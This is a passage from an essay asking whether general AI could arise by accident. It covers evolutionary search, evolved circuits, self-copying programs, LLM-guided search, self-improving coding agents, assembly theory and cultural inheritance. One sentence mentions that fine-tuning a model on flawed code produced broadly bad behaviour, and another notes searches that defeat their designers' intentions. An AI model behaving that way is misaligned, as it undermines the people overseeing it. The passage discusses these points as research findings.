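Evolution shows that at least one path of useful steps leads to intelligence. Simple nerve nets helped animals move and feed long before any animal could reason. But each step was useful because it improved survival, and someone searching for intelligence directly would need a different way to tell which steps were useful.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to show how such a test can fail. If we bred bacteria for high scores on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, so the test would provide no guidance until something as intelligent as a human child already existed. A test can also mislead by rewarding changes that lead to a dead end. Clune points out that rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came from work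 on radar.

Pretraining an LLM largely avoids the first problem, because even a small improvement in prediction reduces the loss. This helps explain how LLMs acquired abilities that nobody programmed. Those abilities are probably the best evidence that a search can find parts of intelligence that nobody designed, although people chose the network, the text and the score, and paid for an enormous amount of computing.

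Nobody knows how many different programs would count as intelligent. The number is probably vast, since no two human brains have the same wiring. But the difficulty of a blind search depends on how many bits have to be right. Even if only 100 did, the search would need about 10³⁰ tries. A million computers that each tested one program a second would take about two million times the age of the universe.

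One second would also be far too short to test a candidate fairly. Nobody can judge a program that learns until it has learned something, just as a newborn baby would fail almost any test of intelligence. A blind search would therefore have to spend a lot of time and computation training each candidate, or it would discard the right program unrecognized.

### Circuits that worked in unexpected ways

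In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real chip whose internal connections users can reconfigure (Thompson 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson loaded each candidate design onto the chip, measured how well it did, and bred new designs from the better ones.

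*Evolvable hardware* reports that a string of 1,800 bits described each design, which allows about 10⁵⁴² possible designs, and that the circuit performed well after 3,500 rounds. Thompson kept a population of 50 designs, so the search took about 175,000 tests. It could succeed because a circuit that separated the tones slightly scored better than one that didn't separate them at all.

The finished circuit had no clock, the regular pulse that synchronizes most digital circuits, and used no components outside the chip. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) adds that some parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential. Thompson had supplied the chip, the tones and the scoring, and had deliberately lifted the usual design rules, but he hadn't planned how the circuit would work.

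Bird and Layzell describe a stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Their search tried different connections between transistors and kept the arrangements whose output came closest to the right frequency. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, the search eventually produced a steady wave, but the researchers could find no oscillator in the circuit. Tracks on the circuit board were acting as an antenna, picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which the circuit then amplified.

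Bird thought "one sudden key mutation" had probably let the circuit pick up radio signals, according to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002). If so, a search that had been improving step by step suddenly found a new kind of component.

Bird and Layzell supplied the transistors, the switches between them and the score, but didn't assign roles to the parts. In their abstract, reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, they list three features that made the result possible: the parts had no assigned roles, they responded to many kinds of stimulus, and the circuit was tested in a real environment. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor this way, an electrochemical "ear" by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. Bird later wrote that both devices depended on relaxing many conventional engineering constraints.

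*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such surprises and reports that many people in the field can describe a search that defeated their intentions or exposed a bug in their code. Like Yaqub's collection of lucky finds, these anecdotes show that such surprises can happen but not how often. In Thompson's case and in Bird and Layzell's, the surprise was how the circuit achieved a high score. The evolved radio produced the wave that the score rewarded, and there is no sign that it could do anything more general.

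### Self-copying programs from random code

Some experiments have no score. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers, have long worked with programs that copy themselves. The best-known early system, Tierra, started with a self-copying program written by hand. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza later found self-copying programs by random search.

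In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then split the pair again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing rewarded them for doing so. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in 40 percent of the runs of the experiment.

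The researchers had still supplied a lot of structure. They used a programming language with only ten instructions, including two that copy a byte and two that form a loop, which are nearly all a program needs to copy itself. Programs and data also shared the same memory, so copying a program was no harder than copying data.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. To check whether the self-copying programs were already present at the start, the researchers ran 1,000 soups for just 128 rounds, and such programs took over in only three. But a self-copying program can die out before it spreads, so counting takeovers misses some of these programs.

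A follow-up by some of the same researchers tested directly for self-copying and reached a different conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first one that could copy itself.

| Where the programs came from | Programs tested before the first success |
|---|---|
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| The soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
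| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way of finding the first self-copying program, though such a program needed it to spread. Choosing the right mixture of bytes worked better, making success about 300 times as likely as with completely random bytes. The number 64 helped because it is the length of a program, which makes it easier to line up the original with its copy. This small piece of human knowledge alone made the search almost five times as fast.

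The result also shows how much the odds improve when many programs count as a hit. A 64-byte program has 512 bits, so the odds of randomly generating any particular one are about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴. Yet one random program in 29 million could copy itself, as if only about 25 bits had to be right. An estimate based on the program's length alone would have been too low by more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

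Self-copying programs did not arise in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and a variant designed to allow shorter self-copying programs. The shortest they could write for the variant was 25 bytes, or 200 bits. When they put a self-copying program into the soup, its copies often took over, but no self-copying program appeared on its own in billions of executions. Finding a particular 200-bit program takes about 10⁶⁰ random tries, and programs that could almost copy themselves had no advantage in the soup.

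These experiments make it plausible that evolution can start by accident in a computer. They are much weaker evidence that an intelligence could arise that way, because copying is a very simple task and a 64-byte program has little room for anything else. Evolution would also have to continue for a long time in an environment where greater intelligence helped programs survive.

### Evolving a way to learn

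AutoML-Zero, a Google project, comes closer to the question because it searched for programs that learn (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020). The search started with empty programs. It repeatedly picked a few programs, copied the one that learned best, and changed the copy at random, for example by adding or removing an instruction.

Only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method at the simple task of fitting a linear relationship. For slightly harder tasks, the proportion was as low as one in a trillion. Evolutionary search was about five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew with difficulty.

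In one experiment, an evolutionary search looked for programs that could reproduce the outputs of small neural networks. With only one network to reproduce, the search produced a program with that network's weights written into it. A fixed set of weights no longer worked when the experiment used up to 100 different networks, so a successful program had to learn its weights. The search then produced a two-layer neural network along with backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error.

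This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the length of the program. They then tried a freer version with 65 mathematical operations, chosen to be no harder than high-school level. The programs had to learn to sort small pictures into two categories, such as two kinds of object.

In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of categories. After tuning, the best program was 84.1 percent accurate on full-sized versions of the pictures, compared with 82.2 percent for the hand-designed network. That program used several techniques that people had already invented, such as combining the weights from different stages of training.

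Real and colleagues ran a huge search and gave it considerable guidance. At the speeds they report, 10,000 processes running for five days would get through something like ten trillion programs, many of them duplicates. The researchers divided every program into three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning, and supplied the loop that fed it examples. They acknowledge that this limited what evolution could find. For instance, programs had no loops of their own, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately.

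AutoML-Zero shows that a search can find a learning method that nobody wrote into it. But the researchers were looking for learning methods, and the one they found slightly improved on techniques that were already decades old. That method is still very far from a general intelligence.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune proposes using search to produce general AI on purpose. An "AI-generating algorithm" would search for good network designs, search for good learning methods, and create the environments in which AIs learn. Clune considers the third task the hardest and least studied. He thinks this approach is more likely than assembling AI by hand to produce general AI first, though he is very uncertain.

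A direct test of intelligence would guide the search poorly, so Clune wants the algorithm to keep generating new challenges and save whatever can solve them. General AI might eventually be one of the solutions. A program called POET, which he helped develop, does this on a small scale with simulated walking robots and obstacle courses. It makes slightly altered copies of courses that the robots can already handle, and discards any that are too easy or too hard. It also tries out robots from one course on others. A robot trained on another course often replaced one that had stopped improving, so learning on one course helped solve others.

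POET could produce only obstacle courses, and Clune says that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an AI that can drive or write poetry. These limits are a strong reason to doubt that a program for laying out computer chips would become generally intelligent. Chip design poses hard problems, but an AI can keep getting better at them without learning anything about people, language or most of the world. The text used to train LLMs covers all of these subjects, so unplanned general abilities are much more likely to appear in LLMs.

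If Clune's approach worked, it would produce an intelligence that nobody designed, though people would have been looking for it. They might still be surprised by when it appeared and how capable it was. Clune says small teams can start work on such algorithms now, while assembling AI by hand might eventually need something like the Apollo programme. But he expects the algorithms to need extraordinary amounts of computing, which would favour the largest companies.

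### Search guided by language models

Most random changes to a program break it. An LLM that has learned from human code can suggest changes that make sense, so the search has to get far fewer bits right by luck. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for more changes.

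*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier system that used smaller LLMs. FunSearch used millions of LLM suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can change hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 or 20.

AlphaEvolve has found things that its users didn't know. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was regularly using it to help design the company's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

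The users still decide what counts as success. They provide a description of the problem, a starting program and usually the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues say preparing these took a few hours on average for their mathematical problems. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when the score doesn't improve smoothly, which is the same problem as with the IQ tests for bacteria.

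Much of what these systems achieve is fairly ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of change. About 30 percent of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. On the mathematical problems, the researchers took 15 programs from partway through a run and tuned their settings with a standard method. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

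Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 cases where a run had reached a new best score and gave an LLM the same prompt again. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score. Many different programs can therefore provide most of the same benefit, so such improvements are much easier to find than any particular program.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, an LLM with software that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent repeatedly rewrote this software, and the researchers tested each new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start.

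The system kept an archive of every version that could still edit code, including mediocre ones. This mattered because performance dipped twice along the line of versions that led to the best agent. When the researchers kept only the latest version, progress was slower, because one bad change made later improvements harder. An archive helps a search get past a temporary drop in performance, as long as some later change makes up for it.

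Zhang and colleagues supplied the LLM, which never changed, along with the tests and the rules for choosing which version to modify. The improvements were sensible but unsurprising, such as better editing tools and making several attempts at a task. Most strikingly, a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 59.5 percent in the finished software and 19 percent in the original, although the search had never used that model. Much of the ability was already in the LLM, as it is when prompts and tools help LLMs on ARC-AGI-3.

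Later systems have removed some of the fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version by how well its descendants perform overall. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. These changes give a search more room to produce results its designers didn't expect. But a search that starts with a capable LLM looks for improvements to an intelligence that people have already built, so it provides little evidence about the odds of finding one from scratch.

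### How much computing did evolution use?

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. If simulating one neuron for one second takes 1,000 FLOP, the total is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

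That figure is based on a very simple model of a neuron. Shulman and Bostrom's full range, which allows for cruder and more detailed models, was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second for a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems did about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation, more than a trillion times what any AI training run has used so far.

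People could probably find intelligence with much less computing than this. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and each change could be tested only as fast as animals grew up and bred. Training a neural network is also far more efficient than random mutation, because the algorithm calculates how to change each weight. But the estimates count only nervous systems, and simulating bodies and their environment could take much more computing.

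The estimates also don't account for how lucky evolution on Earth may have been. Any creature that asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Suppose evolution produces intelligence on only one suitable planet in 10¹⁵. In a large enough universe, intelligence would still evolve on some planets, and their inhabitants would see a history much like ours. Repeating evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence would then take about 10¹⁵ attempts on average, which would raise Cotra's figure from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁶ FLOP.

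How long evolution took doesn't settle the matter either, because a hard step can look much easier than it was. If a necessary step takes a trillion years on average, but a planet stays habitable for only a few billion, everyone who exists to measure it will find that it took a few billion years at most.

How much weight to give this depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Some philosophers think our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, and those theories tend to make intelligence easy to evolve. Others reject this reasoning and think we can learn very little from our own evolution about how likely intelligence is to evolve.

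Shulman and Bostrom point to evidence that is less affected by this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved sophisticated problem-solving separately from the line that led to humans. Our existence required intelligent ancestors but didn't require clever octopuses, so finding them suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to clever animals doesn't take extraordinary luck. The evidence doesn't extend to language and science, which have appeared in only one lineage on Earth.

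## Does an intelligence need a lineage and a long development?

Language and science may be rare because so much has to exist before them. People needed speech before they could invent writing, and writing before they could write down a theory of gravity. If every intelligence needs a similar chain of earlier forms, an experiment that starts from ordinary materials can't unexpectedly produce one. The title of a short 2025 essay, *We Will Not Accidentally Create AGI*, states that conclusion.

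When people say that an intelligence needs a lineage and a long development, some mean the physical history of complex objects, some mean the amount of computation it takes to produce them, and some mean what a mind has to learn from other minds. Most of these people were trying to explain life or human culture, so applying their ideas to AI takes extra assumptions.

### Assembly theory

The astrobiologist Sara Walker argues in *AI Is Life* that nothing as complex as a raven or ChatGPT ever appears spontaneously, and that both are products of several billion years of selection. Ravens required dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT required human language, which in turn required the human line to split from the other apes.

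Walker and the chemist Leroy Cronin helped develop assembly theory, a proposed way to measure how much history an object needs. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins that will build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. *Understanding Assembly Indices*, a guide from Cronin's research group, uses the word ABRACADABRA as an example. Adding its eleven letters one at a time takes ten joins, but reusing ABRA reduces the number to seven, which is the word's assembly index. Three joins make ABRA, three more extend it to ABRACAD, and the seventh attaches another copy of ABRA.

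A high assembly index doesn't prove that anything selected the object, because a series of flukes could produce a single copy. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, therefore also count identical copies. If an object takes many steps to build and many copies of it exist, some process is probably making it repeatedly.

Cronin and Walker (2026) use this reasoning in *The Physics of Causation* to calculate a threshold. Suppose a sample contains *N* molecules, and each join could lead to any of *b* new structures. If nothing favours one structure over another, they expect *N*/(1 + *b*)ᵈ⁺¹ copies of any particular object that takes *d* joins. With 10²⁰ molecules and *b* equal to 12, that comes to about 25,000 copies at 13 joins and about 2,000 at 14. A typical laboratory instrument needs about 10,000 copies to detect a molecule,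 so it shouldn't find anything beyond 13 joins unless some process has been selecting the steps. Even a sample with as many molecules as there are atoms in the observable universe would run out of copies at around 71 joins.

The cancer drug Taxol has an index of 23, yet a gram of Pacific yew bark contains about 10¹⁶ molecules of it. On this argument, some process must have selected the steps that lead to Taxol, and that process was the yew's evolution.

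Cronin and Walker chose 12 for *b* because it gives a threshold of 13, the highest index that an earlier experiment had found in samples without life. So the formula extends that observation to larger samples but doesn't test it. There are also apparent exceptions to the threshold. *Demystifying Assembly Theory*, an overview of the dispute, describes how Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated indices in the teens and higher for molecules that form in minerals without life.

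### Is the index just compression?

A compression program shortens a file by storing a repeated passage once and referring back to it, much as the second ABRA reuses the first. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue that the assembly index belongs to the same family of methods as ZIP compression and adds nothing to them. They report that existing measures separate living from non-living samples at least as well. They also object that the shortest way to build something may have little to do with how it formed. For example, chemical reactions happen all over a molecule in parallel.

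Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, reply in defence of the theory in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025). They show that the index differs from several standard measures, including Shannon entropy, which in its simplest form depends only on how often each symbol occurs. Two strings from Bieniawski's *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) illustrate the difference. Both 01010101 and 00011101 are half zeros and half ones, so they have the same entropy, but the first takes three joins, because each join after the first doubles the string, and the second takes six.

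The critics are still right that the index is a kind of compression. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, proved that for strings the index equals the size of the smallest set of rules that each join two pieces and together generate the string. Finding that set is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Ordinary compression programs find good answers, but not always the best one. Bieniawski tested eight of them, and the best overestimated the index by about 4 percent on average for the most complex strings of zeros and ones. For similar strings made of four symbols, it was exactly right.

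For AI, the choice of basic parts matters more than how original the index is. *Demystifying Assembly Theory* points out that evolution keeps adding to the available parts, so something that once took many steps takes few after the right part exists. The essay suggests counting the remaining joins separately from the innovations that produced today's parts.

In AI research, the number of steps needed to build something depends heavily on the starting point. A student who trains a small neural network in an afternoon might write only a few dozen lines of code, because the work relies on chips, programming libraries and a dataset that took other people decades to develop. Building the same network from raw materials, with no existing code or data, would take an enormous number of steps.

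Cronin and Walker accept that as a lineage adds new objects, the threshold recedes, "allowing spontaneous combination to make more complex things." They also count a chemist's purified ingredients and controlled conditions as a form of selection. By that standard, any surprising result in an AI laboratory has a long lineage behind it, even if nobody intended the result. Walker adds that selection by people is more directed than natural selection and arguably much more efficient.

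Even if assembly theory is right, it rules out only a mind that forms from raw materials with no history of selection, which hardly anyone who worries about accidental AGI expects.

### Logical depth

Computers change the question, as an example from Kempes and colleagues shows. They consider a chain-like molecule whose links spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short program can calculate those digits, but on a planet without computers the molecule would still have to form link by link, so the existence of a short program wouldn't make it more likely to appear. The hard part was building the first machines that could run programs. Now that people have built them, a short program can make its output feasible to produce, as long as it doesn't take too long to run.

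Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, measures complexity by that running time, which he calls logical depth. He imagines monkeys typing random programs into a computer. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the computer eventually produces a string *x* and stops, and let *P*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that it does so within *t* steps. The string is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if

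*P*ₜ(*x*)/*P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ

If *b* is 100, programs that finish within *t* steps account for less than one part in 10³⁰ of the total chance of producing *x*. Anyone who finds *x* can therefore be almost certain that it took more than *t* steps to produce.

A million zeros are shallow, because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because although no short program produces them, a long one that contains the list can print it straight away. The second million digits of π might be deep, since the known short programs need a long calculation to reach them, but Bennett notes that this is unproven. He also distinguishes depth from age. An old rock is shallow if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly, while a fossil is deep because only a long evolution plausibly explains it.

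Bennett proved a "slow-growth law" for depth. According to the abstract of his 1988 paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), no fast deterministic process can turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast process that involves chance has only a small probability of doing so. Slow processes can do it, which is how life could become complex.

*Organized Complexity* (2016) connects this law to the intuition that new structures can't arise quickly in biological, cultural or technological evolution. But the proof concerns strings and computing steps, and applying it to minds and years requires several further assumptions. If the law did hold for technology, it would come close to ruling out a sudden or accidental AGI.

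One problem is that the law requires a long computation to produce a deep object but sets no minimum time, and a computer can take many steps quickly. A person doing one step a second would need about three trillion years for 10²⁰ steps. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish in little more than a day.

Bennett also did not prove that intelligence has to be deep. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) calls an object "ambitious" if it starts a computer on a long computation that eventually ends. Such an object can itself be shallow, because it contains no evidence that anybody has already done the computation. A simple learning program could be both ambitious and shallow. The trained mind would be deep and take a long computation to produce, but somebody might find the program itself in an afternoon.

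It would also be hard to check, because no general method can prove that a string is shallow, and proving that one is deep takes an exponential amount of work.

Even if intelligence is deep, it could become much more useful without becoming much deeper. Adding the last component to an unfinished word processor, for example, would hardly change the program's depth but could make it useful. So the law's limit on how suddenly depth can grow doesn't limit how suddenly abilities can.

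For AI, the most important assumption is that the process starts with shallow ingredients. In Bennett's example, a bottle of sterile nutrient solution will almost certainly never turn into bacteria if left alone, but it soon fills with them if someone adds a single bacterium. This is consistent with the law, because one bacterium is already nearly as complex as a bottle full of its descendants. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) makes the general point that if an easy process has a deep result, its source must have been deep already.

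Two shallow objects can even combine quickly into a deep one. Bennett shows this with two strings that each look random but reveal a deep string when a computer compares them bit by bit, like a coded message and its key. Producing such a matching pair takes a long computation, so the depth was already in the pair, although nobody could have seen it in either string alone.

A company that trains an LLM starts with a huge collection of books, proofs and computer programs, which are about as far from random strings as anything people have made. Bennett's law therefore gives no reason to expect that turning them into an intelligence will take as long as producing them did.

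### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered how to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. About sixty programmers working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if they discarded nothing.

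Turing wanted something faster, so he suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teachers would do the rest.

He expected to need several attempts, and compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. But he thought people could search faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

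Turing's plan shortens the development but doesn't remove it, because the machine still has to be educated. Accidents are also possible under this plan. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the machine, so the teacher might not notice that it had learned more than the lessons were meant to teach.

In an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing put more emphasis on the role of other people. He wrote that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. In his account, people spend about twenty years absorbing techniques from others and may then add a few of their own, so he saw the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community.

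### Culture as a store of discoveries

Later research has largely supported Turing's view of the community. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), describes a "ratchet effect", in which people copy each other accurately enough for an improvement to survive until somebody improves it again. Tomasello suggests that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish people from other apes.

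In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that people develop the ability to learn from others before they acquire most of the knowledge and skills it gives them.

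In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases of capable adults who lost access to the right culture. One case is that of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861 and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Aboriginal people ate regularly. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, but the local people prepared it in ways that protected them. Burke and Wills apparently didn't know all the steps, and they grew weaker and died even though they were eating plenty of it.

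Henrich argues that no individual worked out the full recipe. People copied those who did well, often without knowing why each step mattered, and useful steps accumulated over generations. He also argues that larger and better-connected populations can maintain more complicated techniques, because they have more people to learn from and more chances for a lucky improvement. Culture is therefore a search that keeps partial results, so it can find things that blind search can't.

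In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did science. Chollet concludes that people's circumstances are mainly what limit them, so a machine with a better brain wouldn't suddenly become far more capable than everyone else.

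The evidence supports Chollet's claim that a brain isn't enough for intelligence, but neither is civilisation. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. They continued for nine months, but Gua never learned to speak. How much anyone gets from the same books depends on the learner, so building a much better learner could have a large effect even if the civilisation around it had not changed.

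His argument is strongest against an AI that starts with an excellent brain but no access to human knowledge. That picture of AI was more natural in 2017, before LLMs, than it is now.

### Inheriting the lineage

Something that took a long time to develop can be passed on quickly. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus and put it on a sound footing, but a student can learn it in a year without repeating their failed attempts. In the same way, the seventh join in ABRACADABRA adds four letters at once because ABRA already exists.

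Pretraining passes human writing on to an LLM in much the same way. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A person reading at normal speed, without sleeping, would need about 90,000 years to finish that much text. Meta's computers processed it in months. Anyone could then copy the finished model in hours, and the copy needed no training.

The main reply to the claim that the need for a lineage makes a sudden AGI impossible is that most of that lineage may already exist. Even if AGI depends on billions of years of evolution, thousands of years of culture and decades of computer science, the time to AGI depends only on what is left if nearly all of that has already happened and an AI can inherit it. The last step could be small or large, however many steps came before it. The transatlantic telegraph, for example, depended on decades of earlier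 work with batteries, wires and insulation, but it still put message speed about two thousand years ahead of the trend.

Much of what people know has never been written down for an AI to inherit, though, such as how to tell by feel that a bolt is tight enough, and scientists publish few of their failed experiments. An AI also can't inherit discoveries that nobody has made. Inheriting human culture could therefore bring an AI quickly to roughly the level of human experts, but to go well beyond them it would need to find things out for itself, through experiments, calculation or practice. The reply that AI can inherit human culture is a better argument for a fast arrival of AGI than for a fast takeoff afterwards.

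### AlphaZero's development

AlphaZero shows that some knowledge doesn't need to be inherited. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave the program the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and adjusted its network to predict good moves and likely winners. After four hours of training, it played better chess than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time.

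AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out, and later abandoned some of them for variations of its own. A program could therefore rebuild in days, and partly improve on, a culture that took people centuries to develop.

These programs did have a long development in terms of computation, but it took very little time. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Two people playing hour-long games day and night would need about 5,000 years to play as many. This fits Bennett's law well, because the program went through a very long computation before it became strong.

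AlphaZero also had a lineage. Its designers used a search method from older Go programs, a type of network that others had developed for recognising images, and what they had learned from building the original AlphaGo, which had trained on human games. So although AlphaZero didn't learn from chess players, it relied heavily on knowledge that computer scientists had built up.

It is hard to know how far this generalises. In chess, a computer can simulate every move perfectly and always determine who won. An AI learning medicine from scratch would have no such simulator and might have to wait months to find out whether a treatment worked. For subjects like that, inheriting what people already know saves the most time. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess because a computer can check many of the answers, so an AI could go far beyond the knowledge it inherited without waiting for events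 in the physical world.

### The size of the human genome

The small size of the human genome is another reason to think the starting point could be simple. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries at most two bits and the total is less than 800 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list one by one. Much of what evolution passes on must therefore be a set of rules for growing a brain that can learn, which is close to what Turing hoped.

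Byrnes uses the small size of the genome to argue that a powerful learning method could be short enough for a small team to find. The genome's size limits how much somebody would have to write, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to work out what to write, because a short string can take an enormous amount of searching to find. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett makes the same point about depth, noting that a microscopic fossil or a single DNA molecule can contain evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

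Each newborn child inherits the results of almost four billion years of evolution in a genome of less than 800 megabytes, and doesn't have to repeat any of that evolution. If somebody discovered an equally compact method for AI, it could spread across the world in minutes, even if it had taken decades of research to find.

Producing a scientist takes a culture as well as a good genome. People with nearly the same genes as ours lived for more than 100,000 years without writing. An AI that used a newly discovered learning method would also need training, but its developers wouldn't have to wait for a culture to form, because the text, software and training tasks already exist.

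### Which accidents are still possible?

The need for a lineage makes some accidents extremely unlikely. The telephone network in Clarke's story, for example, has no lineage and nothing to learn from. If trained minds are deep, a short program that became intelligent within seconds, with no data and hardly any computation, would conflict with Bennett's law. Random code is also unlikely to become intelligent, because even a self-copying program is only the start of a lineage.

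The program that lays out computer chips is a harder case because it inherits excellent hardware and good learning methods. But chip designs alone would teach it little about the rest of the world, so its developers would have a long time to notice any wider learning.

But developers now often build specialised systems around an LLM. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on Gemini models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A team that trained or modified such a system for a narrow purpose would start with most of the lineage already in place. The team could produce a general ability without meaning to, just as Betley's team got a model with broadly bad behaviour after fine-tuning it on flawed code. The lineage argument is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that unintended results could happen than it was ten years ago.

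The argument from lineage is weaker still against accidents in which people get much more than they expected. A company training its largest model yet has deliberately built a long lineage, and only the final result would surprise it. The same is true of researchers who try a new learning method on existing data and chips, or someone who finds a better way to use a public model. In all these cases the necessary history already exists, so the argument no longer bears on how large the next step could be.

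The title of *We Will Not Accidentally Create AGI* is probably true of people who start from nothing, but much less certain for everyone else. The argument still implies that an accident would have to happen somewhere with a strong trained model, or with enough data and computing power to train one. A few large companies fit that description best, but anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model inherits most of the same lineage.

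## How much computing power and what kind of substrate are needed?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the development that produced it, but still needs hardware to run it. People who say that intelligence needs a certain substrate may mean living matter, a body that acts in an environment, or simply enough computing power. If intelligence needed living cells, no experiment on computer chips could produce it, by accident or on purpose. If it needed a body, experiments with robots or realistic simulations might still produce it. A need for computing power would exclude only people who can't get enough of it, so it mainly affects who could create advanced AI by accident.

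### Living matter

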